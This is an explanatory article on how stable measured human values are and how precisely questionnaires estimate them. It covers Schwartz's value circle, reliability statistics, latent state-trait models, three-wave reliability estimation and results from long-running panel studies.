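# How Stable Measured Values Are, and How Precisely They Can Be Estimated

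## What a value profile is and how its reliability is measured

A value profile is a set of scores or weights showing how important each of several values is to one person. Values here are goals, such as security, pleasure or the welfare of others, that are broader than opinions about a particular policy. Psychologists build profiles from questionnaires, judgments about moral dilemmas, or long series of choices between two options. They use profiles to explain how people vote or what they study, and a developer could store one in software that acts for its owner. Anyone who uses a profile in these ways assumes that the numbers describe the person and would be much the same if the person answered again. Psychologists check that assumption with several reliability statistics, and a profile can do well on one and badly on another.

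### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known theory of values. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, found his model in 34 articles and the moral foundations approach, described below, in ten. Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. They serve three kinds of need that all humans share: bodily needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. People everywhere should therefore recognise the same values but differ in how important they consider each one.

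An action that serves one value usually helps or hinders others. Someone who pursues personal success can also gain authority over people, but will have less time for a friend in trouble. Schwartz arranged values in a circle, with values that people can pursue in the same act side by side and values that conflict opposite each other. The original theory divided the circle into ten basic values, which fall into four higher-order groups.

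| Higher-order group | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) |
| Conservation | Tradition (the customs of a culture or religion), conformity (restraint of acts that upset others or break rules), security (safety and stability) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources), achievement (success by social standards) |
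| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure), which borders on self-enhancement |

Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and conservation lies opposite openness to change. Neighbouring values blend into each other around the circle, so the boundaries between them are a matter of convenience. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into nineteen values. It splits universalism, for instance, into tolerance, concern for justice, and care for nature.

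The circle also implies that if an outside trait is associated with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz reported roughly this pattern for religiosity among 200 Israeli students. Religiosity correlated 0.48 with tradition, 0.17 with conformity and −0.21 with hedonism.

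### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Most of the evidence on the stability of values comes from versions of one instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people and mark how similar each person is to them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One description for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time." Researchers average each respondent's answers for each value. The word "value" never appears, so respondents do not need to have put their own values into words. Schwartz's earlier instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, had people rate abstract terms such as "equality", and it worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling.

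The questionnaire exists in a 40-item version, a 21-item version that the European Social Survey used from its first round in 2002, and a revised 57-item version with three items for each of the nineteen values. No version specifies a setting such as work or family. All three are meant to measure value traits, or how important each value is to a person in general. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, acknowledges that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around these general ones. A value state is how important a value is to a person during one activity or at one moment.

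Respondents do not always know whether to report their past or present values. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a new 20-item version of the scale, which the European Social Survey adopted in its 2025–26 round. In trial interviews, Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were at present. The team added the word "now" to the instructions. This makes clear that respondents should describe their present selves, but "now" could still mean this year or this afternoon.

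### Other routes to a profile

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on the theory that moral judgment draws on distinct concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the standard 30-item version, respondents first rate how relevant considerations such as another person's suffering are to their judgments of right and wrong, then rate how much they agree with a series of moral statements. Each of the five scores comes from six items.

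Sacrificial dilemmas are short stories in which someone can save several people by harming one, as when a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. A researcher can learn little from a single answer, but can use answers to a set of stories that vary the number of people involved and the kind of harm to estimate how much weight the respondent gives to saving lives and how much to the rule against doing harm.

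Pairwise choices measure relative importance directly. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of personal values*, pointed out that earlier tests of Schwartz's theory had people rate each value separately, and used computerised paired comparisons instead. Ten values make 45 possible pairs, and nineteen make 171. To turn choices into weights, researchers commonly assume that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their weights, for example as 1 / (1 + e^−(w_A − w_B)). Under this formula, if A's weight is one unit higher, the person picks A about 73% of the time. Options can also be concrete, as in a nine-question measure included in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018), in which participants choose among three ways of assigning points to themselves and a stranger.

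### Raw scores and centred scores

Adding the same amount to every weight in the pairwise model changes none of its predictions, so choices reveal only a person's relative priorities. Ratings also reflect how strongly a person agrees with the items overall. Some people mark nearly every portrait as "like me", while others stay near the middle of the scale. Suppose Anna's average over all items is 5.0, with 5.7 for benevolence and 4.0 for power, and Ben's average is 3.6, with 4.3 for benevolence and 2.6 for power. Judged by raw scores, Anna cares more than Ben about both values. A centred score is the raw score minus the person's own mean across all items, so Anna and Ben have the same centred scores, +0.7 for benevolence and −1.0 for power.

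Centring turns a profile into a set of priorities because centred scores, weighted by the number of items behind each, must add up to zero, so one value can rise only if another falls. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, recommends centred scores for comparing people, reasoning that the relative importance of opposing values underlies attitudes and behaviour. Centring also affects measured stability, because if a respondent rates everything half a point higher on a cheerful day, it removes that shift but keeps any change in the order of priorities.

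Centring may discard real information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that people who rate all values low may be less guided by values than others. Centring also changes what a correlation means. In a meta-analysis they discuss, power correlated −0.57 with agreeableness when researchers used centred ratings and −0.25 when they used raw ones. The centred score is the right one for predicting how someone will trade one value against another, but it cannot distinguish a person with strong convictions from an indifferent person with the same ranking.

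### Internal consistency

Internal consistency is the degree to which answers to different questions about the same value agree within one sitting. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. When the items have similar spreads, it is close to

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of items and r their average correlation with each other. Three items that correlate 0.44 on average give an alpha of 0.70, and nine such items give 0.88.

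Alpha rises with the number of items, even when the items measure unrelated traits. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of dementia scales, repeats an earlier calculation for a scale that mixes three unrelated traits, with items that correlate 0.30 within each trait. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen.

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence on the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, pooling answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Alpha, a measure of internal consistency, falls as the circle of values is divided more finely.

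| Scores | Mean alpha across the 49 groups |
|---|---|
| Four higher-order groups | 0.84 |
| Ten basic values | 0.76 |
| Nineteen narrow values | 0.70 |

The four broad scores had alphas above 0.70 in every group. For the nineteen narrow values, Schwartz and Cieciuch set a lenient threshold of 0.60 because each has only three items, and fifteen passed it in at least 41 groups. Personal security averaged 0.58. Humility averaged 0.47 and passed in only four groups. They suggest that researchers may have to accept an unreliable humility score, because humility spans two parts of the circle. By alpha, this is still the most reliable of Schwartz's instruments. The mean alpha for the ten basic values was 0.64 on the 40-item version, 0.61 on the Schwartz Value Survey and 0.57 on the 21-item version.

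A user of these questionnaires therefore has to choose between detail and precision. The new 20-item version is the shortest, with one item for every narrow value except achievement, which has two. Computing an alpha requires at least two items, so achievement is the only narrow value that can have one.

### Statistics that need more than one measurement

The test-retest correlation is the correlation across people between scores on the same instrument at two times. If it is 0.80, the best guess for someone who scored one standard deviation above average in March is a score 0.8 standard deviations above average in April. Because the correlation depends only on people's relative positions, it does not change if everyone scores half a point higher in April.

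The intraclass correlation is the share of variance in repeated measurements that lies between people rather than within them. Suppose people's usual levels have a variance of 0.6, and each person's scores vary around their usual level with a variance of 0.4. The intraclass correlation is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60. Researchers can compute it from any number of occasions, so it suits studies that question the same people dozens of times. Under this definition, a half-point rise in everyone's scores between occasions lowers the correlation, because it adds to the variance within people.

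The standard error of measurement expresses reliability in points on the scale. It equals the standard deviation of scores across people multiplied by √(1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.84, it is 0.4 points, so a measured score of 4.0 is compatible with a true score of roughly 3.2 to 4.8.

A researcher can enter either alpha or a test-retest correlation as the reliability in that formula. A student might answer three hedonism items with 5, 5 and 6 on the last day of a holiday, and with 3, 3 and 4 a week later, before an exam. The answers agree closely on both days, but their average drops from 5.3 to 3.3. If many students shift like this, some up and some down, alpha stays high on each day while the correlation between the two days is low. Alpha treats anything that moves all of a student's answers together on one day as consistency. The 49-group study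 used alpha, so its figures don't show how stable the scores are from one week to the next.

Older figures from Schwartz show that alpha and the test-retest correlation can differ widely. Among Israeli students, alpha was 0.79 for hedonism and only 0.37 for tradition. Yet the test-retest correlation for tradition was 0.81 over two weeks in Israel and 0.80 over six weeks in a German student sample. For hedonism, it was 0.84 in the Israeli sample and 0.65 in the German one. Tradition covers both modesty and religious or family custom. People can hold steady views on each even if the two are only weakly related, which lowers alpha but does not lower the test-retest correlation. The hedonism result is weaker evidence, because the low correlation comes from different students in another country. Still, the choice of statistic affects the standard error. With the Israeli standard deviation of 1.13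 points, the standard error for hedonism is 0.52 using alpha and 0.67 using the six-week correlation.

### Adaptive questionnaires

An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question based on the respondent's earlier answers, so it asks fewer questions whose answers the researcher could have guessed than a fixed one does. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the probability of each answer from the respondent's level on the value and the properties of the question, chiefly how sharply it separates people and at what level it does so best. Researchers estimate these properties beforehand from a large sample. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the respondent's level and picks the remaining question with the most statistical information at that level. A question that almost everyone at that level would answer alike has close to none. Information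 adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately 1/√(information), so the program can stop when the standard error reaches a set target. A target of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 11 units of information and corresponds to a reliability of about 0.91. Halving the target takes four times as much information. Because all the answers come from one session, this standard error does not account for how the same person would answer on another day.

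## Why more questions on one day do not remove day-to-day variation

Averaging a person's answers to many questions reduces the variation that differs from question to question, but not a shift that affects all their answers that day, like the student's before the exam.

### Trait, occasion and error

The psychologist Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed latent state-trait theory to deal with this problem. According to *A theory of states and traits – revised*, observations are fallible and people always make them in some particular situation. Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, give the formal definitions. Imagine that a person could answer the same question many times in the same situation, each time without remembering the earlier answers. The average of those answers is the person's latent state, "latent" because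 nobody can observe it directly. The latent trait is the average over all the situations the person might be in at that time of life. The occasion effect is the state minus the trait, and the error is the actual answer minus the state, so

answer = trait + occasion effect + error.

For a question about values, the state is called the value state and the trait is called the value trait. The trait can change over the years because it is defined for a particular time of life.

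The three parts are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add. T is the variance of the trait across people, S is the occasion variance, and E is the error variance of a single question. Suppose an invented value scale has T = 0.7, S = 0.3 and E = 1.5. The square roots give the typical size of each part in scale points. People's traits typically differ from the group average by about 0.84 points, a person's state on a given day differs from their trait by about 0.55, and a single answer differs from that state by about 1.22. The trait accounts for only 28% of the total variance of 2.5 in single answers, so one answer is a poor guide to the trait.

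### The precision ceiling

If a researcher averages n questions from one day, every answer contains the same trait and the same occasion effect, so both remain in the average unchanged. The errors are independent of each other and partly cancel, which reduces their variance to E/n. If the researcher asks n questions on each of k days, and the occasion effects on those days are independent, these partly cancel too and their variance falls to S/k. The errors now come from nk answers. The error variance of the estimated trait is therefore

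S/k + E/(nk),

and the correlation across people between the estimate and the trait is

√(T / (T + S/k + E/(nk))).

When all the questions are asked on one day, k is 1, and increasing the number of questions, n, does not reduce the day-to-day variation, S. As n grows, the correlation approaches √(T/(T + S)) but cannot exceed it. This limit is the precision ceiling, which is √0.7, or about 0.84, for the invented scale.

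| Questions | Error variance | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on one day | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 30 on one day | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 100 on one day | 0.315 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited number on one day | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 5 on each of two days | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 10 on each of two days | 0.225 | 0.87 |

Asking five questions on each of two days gives as precise an estimate as asking an unlimited number on one day, though the best number per session also depends on what a session costs. The accuracy of predicting a single yes-or-no choice is also limited, because people sometimes change their answer to the same question.

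A researcher cannot detect this problem from one day's answers, because alpha includes the shared occasion effect as part of consistency. For ten questions, alpha is (T + S)/(T + S + E/n) = 1/1.15 = 0.87. This alpha implies a standard error of √0.15, or 0.39 points, but the true standard error is √0.45, or 0.67. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% range based on 0.39 contains the person's trait only about 74% of the time. With 30 questions, the estimate is slightly more precise, with a true standard error of 0.59, but the reported standard error falls to 0.22, so the supposed 95% range contains the trait only about 54% of the time.

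Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level-specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state-trait theory*, present coefficients that separate the two sources of agreement. Consistency is the share of a score's variance due to the trait, occasion specificity is the share due to the occasion, and their sum is the reliability. For the ten-question score, consistency is 0.61 and occasion specificity is 0.26, so reliability is 0.87. If the trait does not change, scores from two independent days would also correlate at 0.61.

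Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Beyond classical metrics* using generalizability theory, which divides the variance of scores among sources such as questions, tasks and occasions. They call occasion a "hidden facet" when everyone attends only one session, because its variance then cannot be separated from lasting differences between people.

How much this matters depends on the size of S. Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003) found occasion variation in all three kinds of trait they examined, with the most in emotional traits, and concluded that reporting only alpha leads researchers to overestimate reliability. In Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026), *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, 1,796 students rated their own physical appearance on the same ten items twice, a week apart. Alpha was 0.92 at the first session. The trait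 accounted for 88% of the variance in scores and the occasion for 5.7%. When the model also allowed for people's different reactions to positively and negatively worded items, the trait's share fell to 82%. In *Exploring Occasion Specificity in the Assessment of DSM-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits*, 611 people completed a personality inventory three times at two-month intervals. Stable traits accounted for 79.5% of the variance and the situation for 7.7%.

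The 88% and 5.7% in the appearance study imply a one-day ceiling of about 0.97, and the personality inventory's figures imply about 0.95. Both ceilings are much higher than the invented scale's 0.84. But neither instrument measures values, and both ask people to describe themselves in general terms, which probably keeps occasion variation low.

### What a second day adds

In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly sampled occasions, about 84 per person. Single responses were seldom highly consistent from one occasion to another, but people's averages over many occasions were very stable.

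The formula S/k + E/(nk) assumes that every answer comes with fresh error, which is not quite true when people see the same questions again. For example, someone content with their present life might reject the item "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", from a well-known life satisfaction scale, every time because of one old regret. In *The Predictive Validity of Item Effect Variables*, Sengewald, Erhardt and Gnambs (2023) treat such lasting personal reactions to an item as a separate influence on answers, alongside the trait, the situation and random error. They leave open whether these reactions are a nuisance or reveal a subtler aspect of the attitude.

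Vispoel and colleagues give these reactions their own term in the error formula. This term shrinks with more questions but not with more occasions. Suppose that 0.5 of the 1.5 in the invented example is of this kind. Asking the same ten questions on two days then gives an error variance of 0.30/2 + 0.5/10 + 1.0/20 = 0.25 and a correlation of 0.86, whereas asking ten new questions on the second day would give 0.87. The loss is greater for short scales. With only three questions per value, as in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, repeating the same questions could not raise the correlation above 0.90, however many days were used.

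Occasions that resemble each other are a more serious problem. Someone who is ill, in love or behind on a deadline on Monday is likely to still be so on Tuesday. If the occasion effects on two days have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is S(1 + r)/2 instead of S/2. With r = 0.5, asking ten questions on each of two days gives a correlation of only 0.84, no better than asking an unlimited number on one day. With r = 1, the occasion effect is the same on both days, so the correlation is 0.81, the same as for twenty questions in one sitting.

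Adding more days of the same kind does not fully solve this. Sessions held during one election campaign, for example, could all contain the same campaign effect. If the occasion effects on any two days have correlation r, the variance of their average approaches rS rather than zero as days are added. With r = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.91 however many sessions there are.

Spacing the sessions out usually helps, because occasion effects are less alike when the sessions are further apart. Suppose the correlation between occasion effects is 0.5 for sessions one day apart and halves with each further day. At three days apart, the correlation is 0.125, and a second session of ten questions brings the estimate to 0.86. At a week apart, the correlation is below 0.01, and the estimate reaches the full 0.87.

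### How a profile ages

A researcher who waits months or years between sessions runs into drift. An occasion effect fades, but a lasting change in the trait does not, and later changes build on earlier ones. If someone uses a profile t years after the measurement, its error variance as an estimate of the person's current trait is

S/k + E/(nk) + D(t),

where D(t) is the variance across people of the change in their traits since then. If the spread of traits in the population stays the same, D(t) equals 2T(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between people's traits at the two dates. More questions or sessions at the time of the original measurement have no effect on D(t).

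Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) discusses the psychologist James Conley's estimate that personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism have an annual stability of 0.98, after correction for unreliable measurement. If value traits changed at this rate, ρ after ten years would be 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, and D would be 0.26. The standard error of a profile from ten questions on one day would rise from 0.67 to 0.84 points, and the profile's correlation with the current trait would fall from 0.78 to 0.64.

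Conley's figure is not very precise, because few of the studies it is based on lasted ten years or more. A constant annual rate of decline implies that the correlation eventually falls to nearly zero. If part of a person's trait is permanent, the correlation will instead level off above zero.

### Why two measurements cannot separate error from change

A researcher has to estimate T, S, E and the rate of drift before using these formulas, and can get some of these estimates from covariances between answers. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* uses the average covariance between measures from different occasions as the trait variance, and subtracts it from the covariance between measures from the same occasion to get the occasion variance. On the invented scale, two questions have a covariance of 0.7 if they are asked on different days and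 1.0 if they are asked on the same day. The difference of 0.3 is S, and the remaining 1.5 of a single question's variance is E.

The calculation needs at least two questions, or two halves of a test, on each occasion. It also assumes that nobody's trait changed between occasions. With only two occasions, the researcher cannot check this, because a change in the trait lowers the covariance between days just as day-to-day variation does.

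The same problem arises when a researcher has a single score from each of two waves (rounds of a study that returns to the same people). The test-retest correlation is then the product of two unknown numbers, the reliability of the scores and the stability of the true scores. A true score is the score without measurement error, and its stability is its correlation from one wave to the next. A test-retest correlation of 0.60 could mean a reliability of 0.60 and a stability of 1.00, a reliability of 1.00 and a stability of 0.60, or a reliability of 0.75 and a stability of 0.80.

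In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third wave can resolve this. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, goes through the derivation. Let R be the reliability, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the stabilities from wave 1 to wave 2 and from wave 2 to wave 3. The three observed correlations are then

r₁₂ = R·s₁₂, r₂₃ = R·s₂₃ and r₁₃ = R·s₁₂·s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both stabilities and leaves

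R = r₁₂·r₂₃ / r₁₃.

The method can separate error from change because fresh error at each wave weakens all three correlations by the same factor, while change accumulates and weakens the correlation over the longest gap most. If neighbouring waves correlate 0.60 and the first and last correlate 0.50, R is 0.72 and each stability is 0.83. If the first and last also correlate 0.60, R is 0.60 and the true scores have not moved relative to each other.

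Valera applied the method to 74 adults who took a test on family planning before a three-day course, immediately after it and six months later. Scores before and after the course correlated only 0.59, but the three-wave estimate of reliability was 0.98, so the low correlation was almost entirely due to real change in what people knew relative to each other, rather than poor measurement. However, the same method gave a stability of 1.26 for an attitude scale that 30 high school students completed, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

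### What the three-wave method assumes

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used Heise's method on the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. For 97 questions about beliefs and values, the median reliability was 0.71. Typical reliability was higher for questions about sex and sexuality (0.84) and lower for questions about race (0.49).

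These estimates assume that errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, that reliability is the same at every wave, and that the first wave affects the third only through the second. The last assumption means that once researchers know a person's true score in 2008, the true score from 2006 does not improve their prediction of the 2010 score. A variant by David and James Wiley assumes equal error variance instead of equal reliability, so reliability can rise or fall as the spread of true scores changes.

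Hout and Hastings suspected that the recession broke this last assumption for employment. Among people without a job in 2008, those who had worked in 2006 were probably more likely to have one again in 2010. Values could follow the same pattern. If someone attaches more importance to security during a crisis and then returns to their old level, the second wave does not show what that level was.

*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations of the assumption about change can strongly bias the reliability estimate, and that the estimate can vary widely between samples, especially when stability is low. In the General Social Survey, five questions had estimated reliabilities near 1.1 and one had an estimate of 10.0, although the maximum is 1. Three waves also leave no spare information for testing the model. As a partial check, Hout and Hastings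 looked at facts that cannot change, such as month of birth, and found estimated stabilities close to 1, as they should be.

Even when all the assumptions hold, Heise's R counts any influence that disappears before the next wave as error. If the invented ten-question score is measured in three waves months apart and there is no drift, all three correlations between waves are 0.61, and R is also 0.61. Yet the ten questions measure each day's value state with a reliability of 0.87. Heo and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of a growth model with only one score per wave. When situational influences were large, the model underestimated the true reliability by about half. A model with two measures per wave recovered it almost exactly.

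Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, encountered this problem in publication records. They counted the articles listed in the Science Citation Index for 240 chemists in each of four successive years and fitted a four-wave version of Heise's model. The model fitted very well, but the estimated reliability of the counts was about 0.64, which would mean that indexing mistakes made up over a third of the variance. When they added a second count from Chemical Abstracts for one of the years, the extended model failed.

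Hargens and colleagues preferred the explanation that each chemist has a slowly changing propensity to publish, and that output in any one year departs from it. On this account, the index measures that year's articles with a reliability of about 0.94 and the propensity with a reliability of about 0.64. A rival model fitted the data equally well, so they could not use statistical fit to decide which explanation was right. But the rival model required the errors of two unconnected indexing organisations to correlate at 0.82, which they found unbelievable. For a value profile, one year's articles correspond to a value state and the propensity to a value trait.

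### Models with more than three waves

Later models allow for both a permanent level and temporary departures from it. David Kenny and Alex Zautra proposed the trait-state-error model, later named STARTS. *Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness* explains that the letters stand for Stable Trait, Autoregressive Trait and State. "Autoregressive" means that part of a person's departure from their permanent level carries over to the next wave. At each wave, the equations in *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research* add a new disturbance to the part that carries over, and then add measurement error.

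Suppose that the invented scale has no drift, that half of each occasion effect carries over to the next wave, and that a researcher asks ten questions at each of four equally spaced waves. The covariance between scores is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 one wave apart, 0.775 two waves apart, and 0.7375 three waves apart. The second drop is half the first, so the covariances are approaching 0.70, the variance of the permanent trait. Heise's formula, using only the first three waves, would give a reliability of 0.81, which matches neither the score's reliability for the trait (0.61) nor its reliability for the state (0.87).

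The researcher needs the fourth wave because the covariances depend on the permanent variance, the temporary variance and the rate at which departures fade, and finding these three unknowns requires at least three different gaps between waves. The calculation assumes that the variances and the rate stay constant. With one score per wave, it also counts as error any influence that disappears before the next wave, so a researcher still needs several questions on each occasion to separate such influences from error.

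### Three things a profile can estimate

The accuracy of a ten-question score depends on whether the user wants to estimate the person's value state now, their long-run trait, or their values at a future date. The table applies the invented figures to all three. For the future date, it uses Conley's annual stability of 0.98 and treats the trait ten years later separately from the state on one particular day that year.

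| What the user wants to know | 10 questions on one day | Unlimited questions on one day | Unlimited questions on many independent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value state that day | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long-run trait | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Trait ten years later | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Value state on one day ten years later | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

When the user wants to measure the value state, the occasion effect is part of the target, so error is the only source of uncertainty, and more questions on the same day can remove it. Questions on other days help little unless the occasions are similar. To estimate the long-run trait, the user needs more days. Predictions of future values remain uncertain even when the present trait is known completely, because future drift is unknown. Predictions for a particular day are also uncertain because that day's events can affect the person's answers.

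The best guess also depends on what is being estimated. Suppose someone scores one point above average on ten questions today. The best guess is that their value state today is 0.87 points above average and their long-run trait is 0.61 points above. For their trait in ten years, the best guess is 0.50 points above average. It is also 0.50 for their state on any one day that year, but with a wider margin of error.

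## How stable value questionnaire scores are over weeks, years and decades

On the invented scale, ten-question scores from two independent days correlated at 0.61. Scores on most real value questionnaires correlate more strongly than that over a few weeks, and about as strongly over three or four years.

### Weeks and months

Even over short intervals, studies of the same instrument can produce different results. Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, reported test-retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for the five scores of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping Morality with a Compass*, found correlations of 0.46 to 0.75. At 0.46, scores on the first test account for only about a fifth of the variance in scores on the second.

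Summaries of the research on values disagree too. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) cites correlations of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, in samples with no particular life changes. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites averages of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Two extra weeks are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.75, so the samples or questionnaires probably differed. Schwartz's figures for tradition and hedonism, 0.65 to 0.84 over two to six weeks, fit the 0.75 average better.

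### One to four years

The GESIS Panel, a random sample of the German public, has answered a 17-item scale measuring Schwartz's four higher-order values every year since 2013. *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory* (Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 between scores one year apart.

Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, questioned American adults four times, about a year apart. Their eight scales, which include materialism and collectivism, contrast self-interest with concern for a wider community. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 over one year and 0.54 to 0.75 over three. Personality traits in the same sample were slightly more stable, at 0.76 to 0.88 over one year and 0.68 to 0.84 over three. Longer scales may explain some of the difference, since the personality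 questionnaire had about ten items per trait and four of the value scales had only four items each.

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The average correlation for the ten basic values was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. These are as high as many one-year figures, so stability depends on more than the length of the interval, and age may be another factor. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found moderate stability. For conservation values, stability was lowest among people aged 25 to 34 and highest among those aged 67 to 73. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo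 and colleagues found medium-to-high stability even in adolescence, among 465 high-school students over three years.

### Panels that ran for decades

In the 1930s the psychologist Lowell Kelly began a study of engaged couples, who answered follow-up questionnaires twenty years later. The questionnaires included the Allport-Vernon scales, which measure six broad values such as religious and economic ones. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) compares the couples' twenty-year correlations on these scales with one-year correlations. Religious values were the most stable over twenty years (0.60) and social values the least (0.32).

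*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses two German panels to study the four higher-order groups of values. The first panel consists of peace activists and sympathisers, who rated ten values every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017. It is selective, because the main analysis covers only the 242 people who kept answering, out of 1,492 who originally left an address for follow-up. The second is a general-population panel that asked about life goals in eight waves between 1990 and 2016. Its scores are crude, because it has only two questions for each group of values and four possible answers to each question.

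Smallenbroek and Stanciu used a Dutch panel of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, who rated 34 values an average of 3.1 times between 2008 and 2019. The scores are centred.

The table lists the results by interval. Each range runs from the least to the most stable value in a study, and the last three rows give intraclass correlations over all waves of a panel.

| Interval | Study | Sample and instrument | Correlation |
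|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Graham and colleagues | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.68–0.82 |
| Weeks | Curry and colleagues | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.46–0.75 |
| One month | Cited by Bardi and colleagues | Several samples | About 0.90 |
| Six weeks | Cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | Average over values | 0.75 |
| One year | Lechner and colleagues | German public, 17 items | 0.65–0.69 |
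| One year | Thalmayer and colleagues | 864 US adults at the start, eight scales | 0.69–0.82 |
| One year | Kelly, in Replication Index | Allport-Vernon scales | 0.68–0.75 |
| Two years | Cited by Bardi and colleagues | Several samples | About 0.60 |
| Two years | Smallenbroek and colleagues | 878 Germans, from about age 21 | 0.35–0.55 |
| Three years | Thalmayer and colleagues | US adults, eight scales | 0.54–0.75 |
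| Three and a half years | Smallenbroek and colleagues | 166 to 194 German activists | 0.48–0.69 |
| Four years | Vecchione and colleagues | 270 young adults, Portrait Values Questionnaire | 0.69, then 0.77 (averages) |
| Nine years | Smallenbroek and colleagues | 912 Germans, from about age 26 | 0.32–0.50 |
| Twenty years | Kelly, in Replication Index | Engaged couples, Allport-Vernon scales | 0.32–0.60 |
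| 11 years, all waves | Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 10,860 Dutch adults | 0.45–0.59 (intraclass) |
| 18 years, all waves | Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 German activists | 0.55–0.58 (intraclass) |
| 26 years, all waves | Smallenbroek and colleagues | 7,833 Germans | 0.45–0.50 (intraclass) |

### How much of the variance within people is change

In the Dutch panel, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.45 for hedonism to 0.59 for conformity. Smallenbroek and Stanciu conclude that the variance divides almost equally into differences between people and "value change within individuals", and that hedonism changes most. But the variance within people also includes measurement error and occasion variation, and either can also lower the intraclass correlation.

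Hedonism is the clearest example of the problem, because its score is a single rating of "a comfortable life". The three-item scores on the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire have a mean alpha of 0.70, which implies a reliability of about 0.44 for one item. A single rating that reliable would produce an intraclass correlation of about 0.44 even if nobody's values changed, and the Dutch figure is 0.45. The Dutch figure is therefore no evidence that hedonism changes more than other values. It doesn't prove that hedonism was stable either, because the Dutch panel used a different questionnaire and people's lasting reactions to an item's wording raise its retest correlation.

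The number of items cannot explain the whole pattern, since benevolence has four items and the second-lowest intraclass correlation (0.49). One possible reason is that nearly everyone rates benevolence highly. When people differ little from each other, the same amount of change within each person makes up a larger share of the total variance.

A one-year retest gives a rough idea of how much of the "change" in the Dutch panel would appear even if people's values had not lastingly changed. Variance within people is 41% to 55% of the total in that panel. In the GESIS Panel, the one-year correlations leave 31% to 35% of the variance unshared, and one year is too short for values to drift much. If the two questionnaires are about equally reliable, well over half of the Dutch within-person variance would appear in any pair of measurements a year apart.

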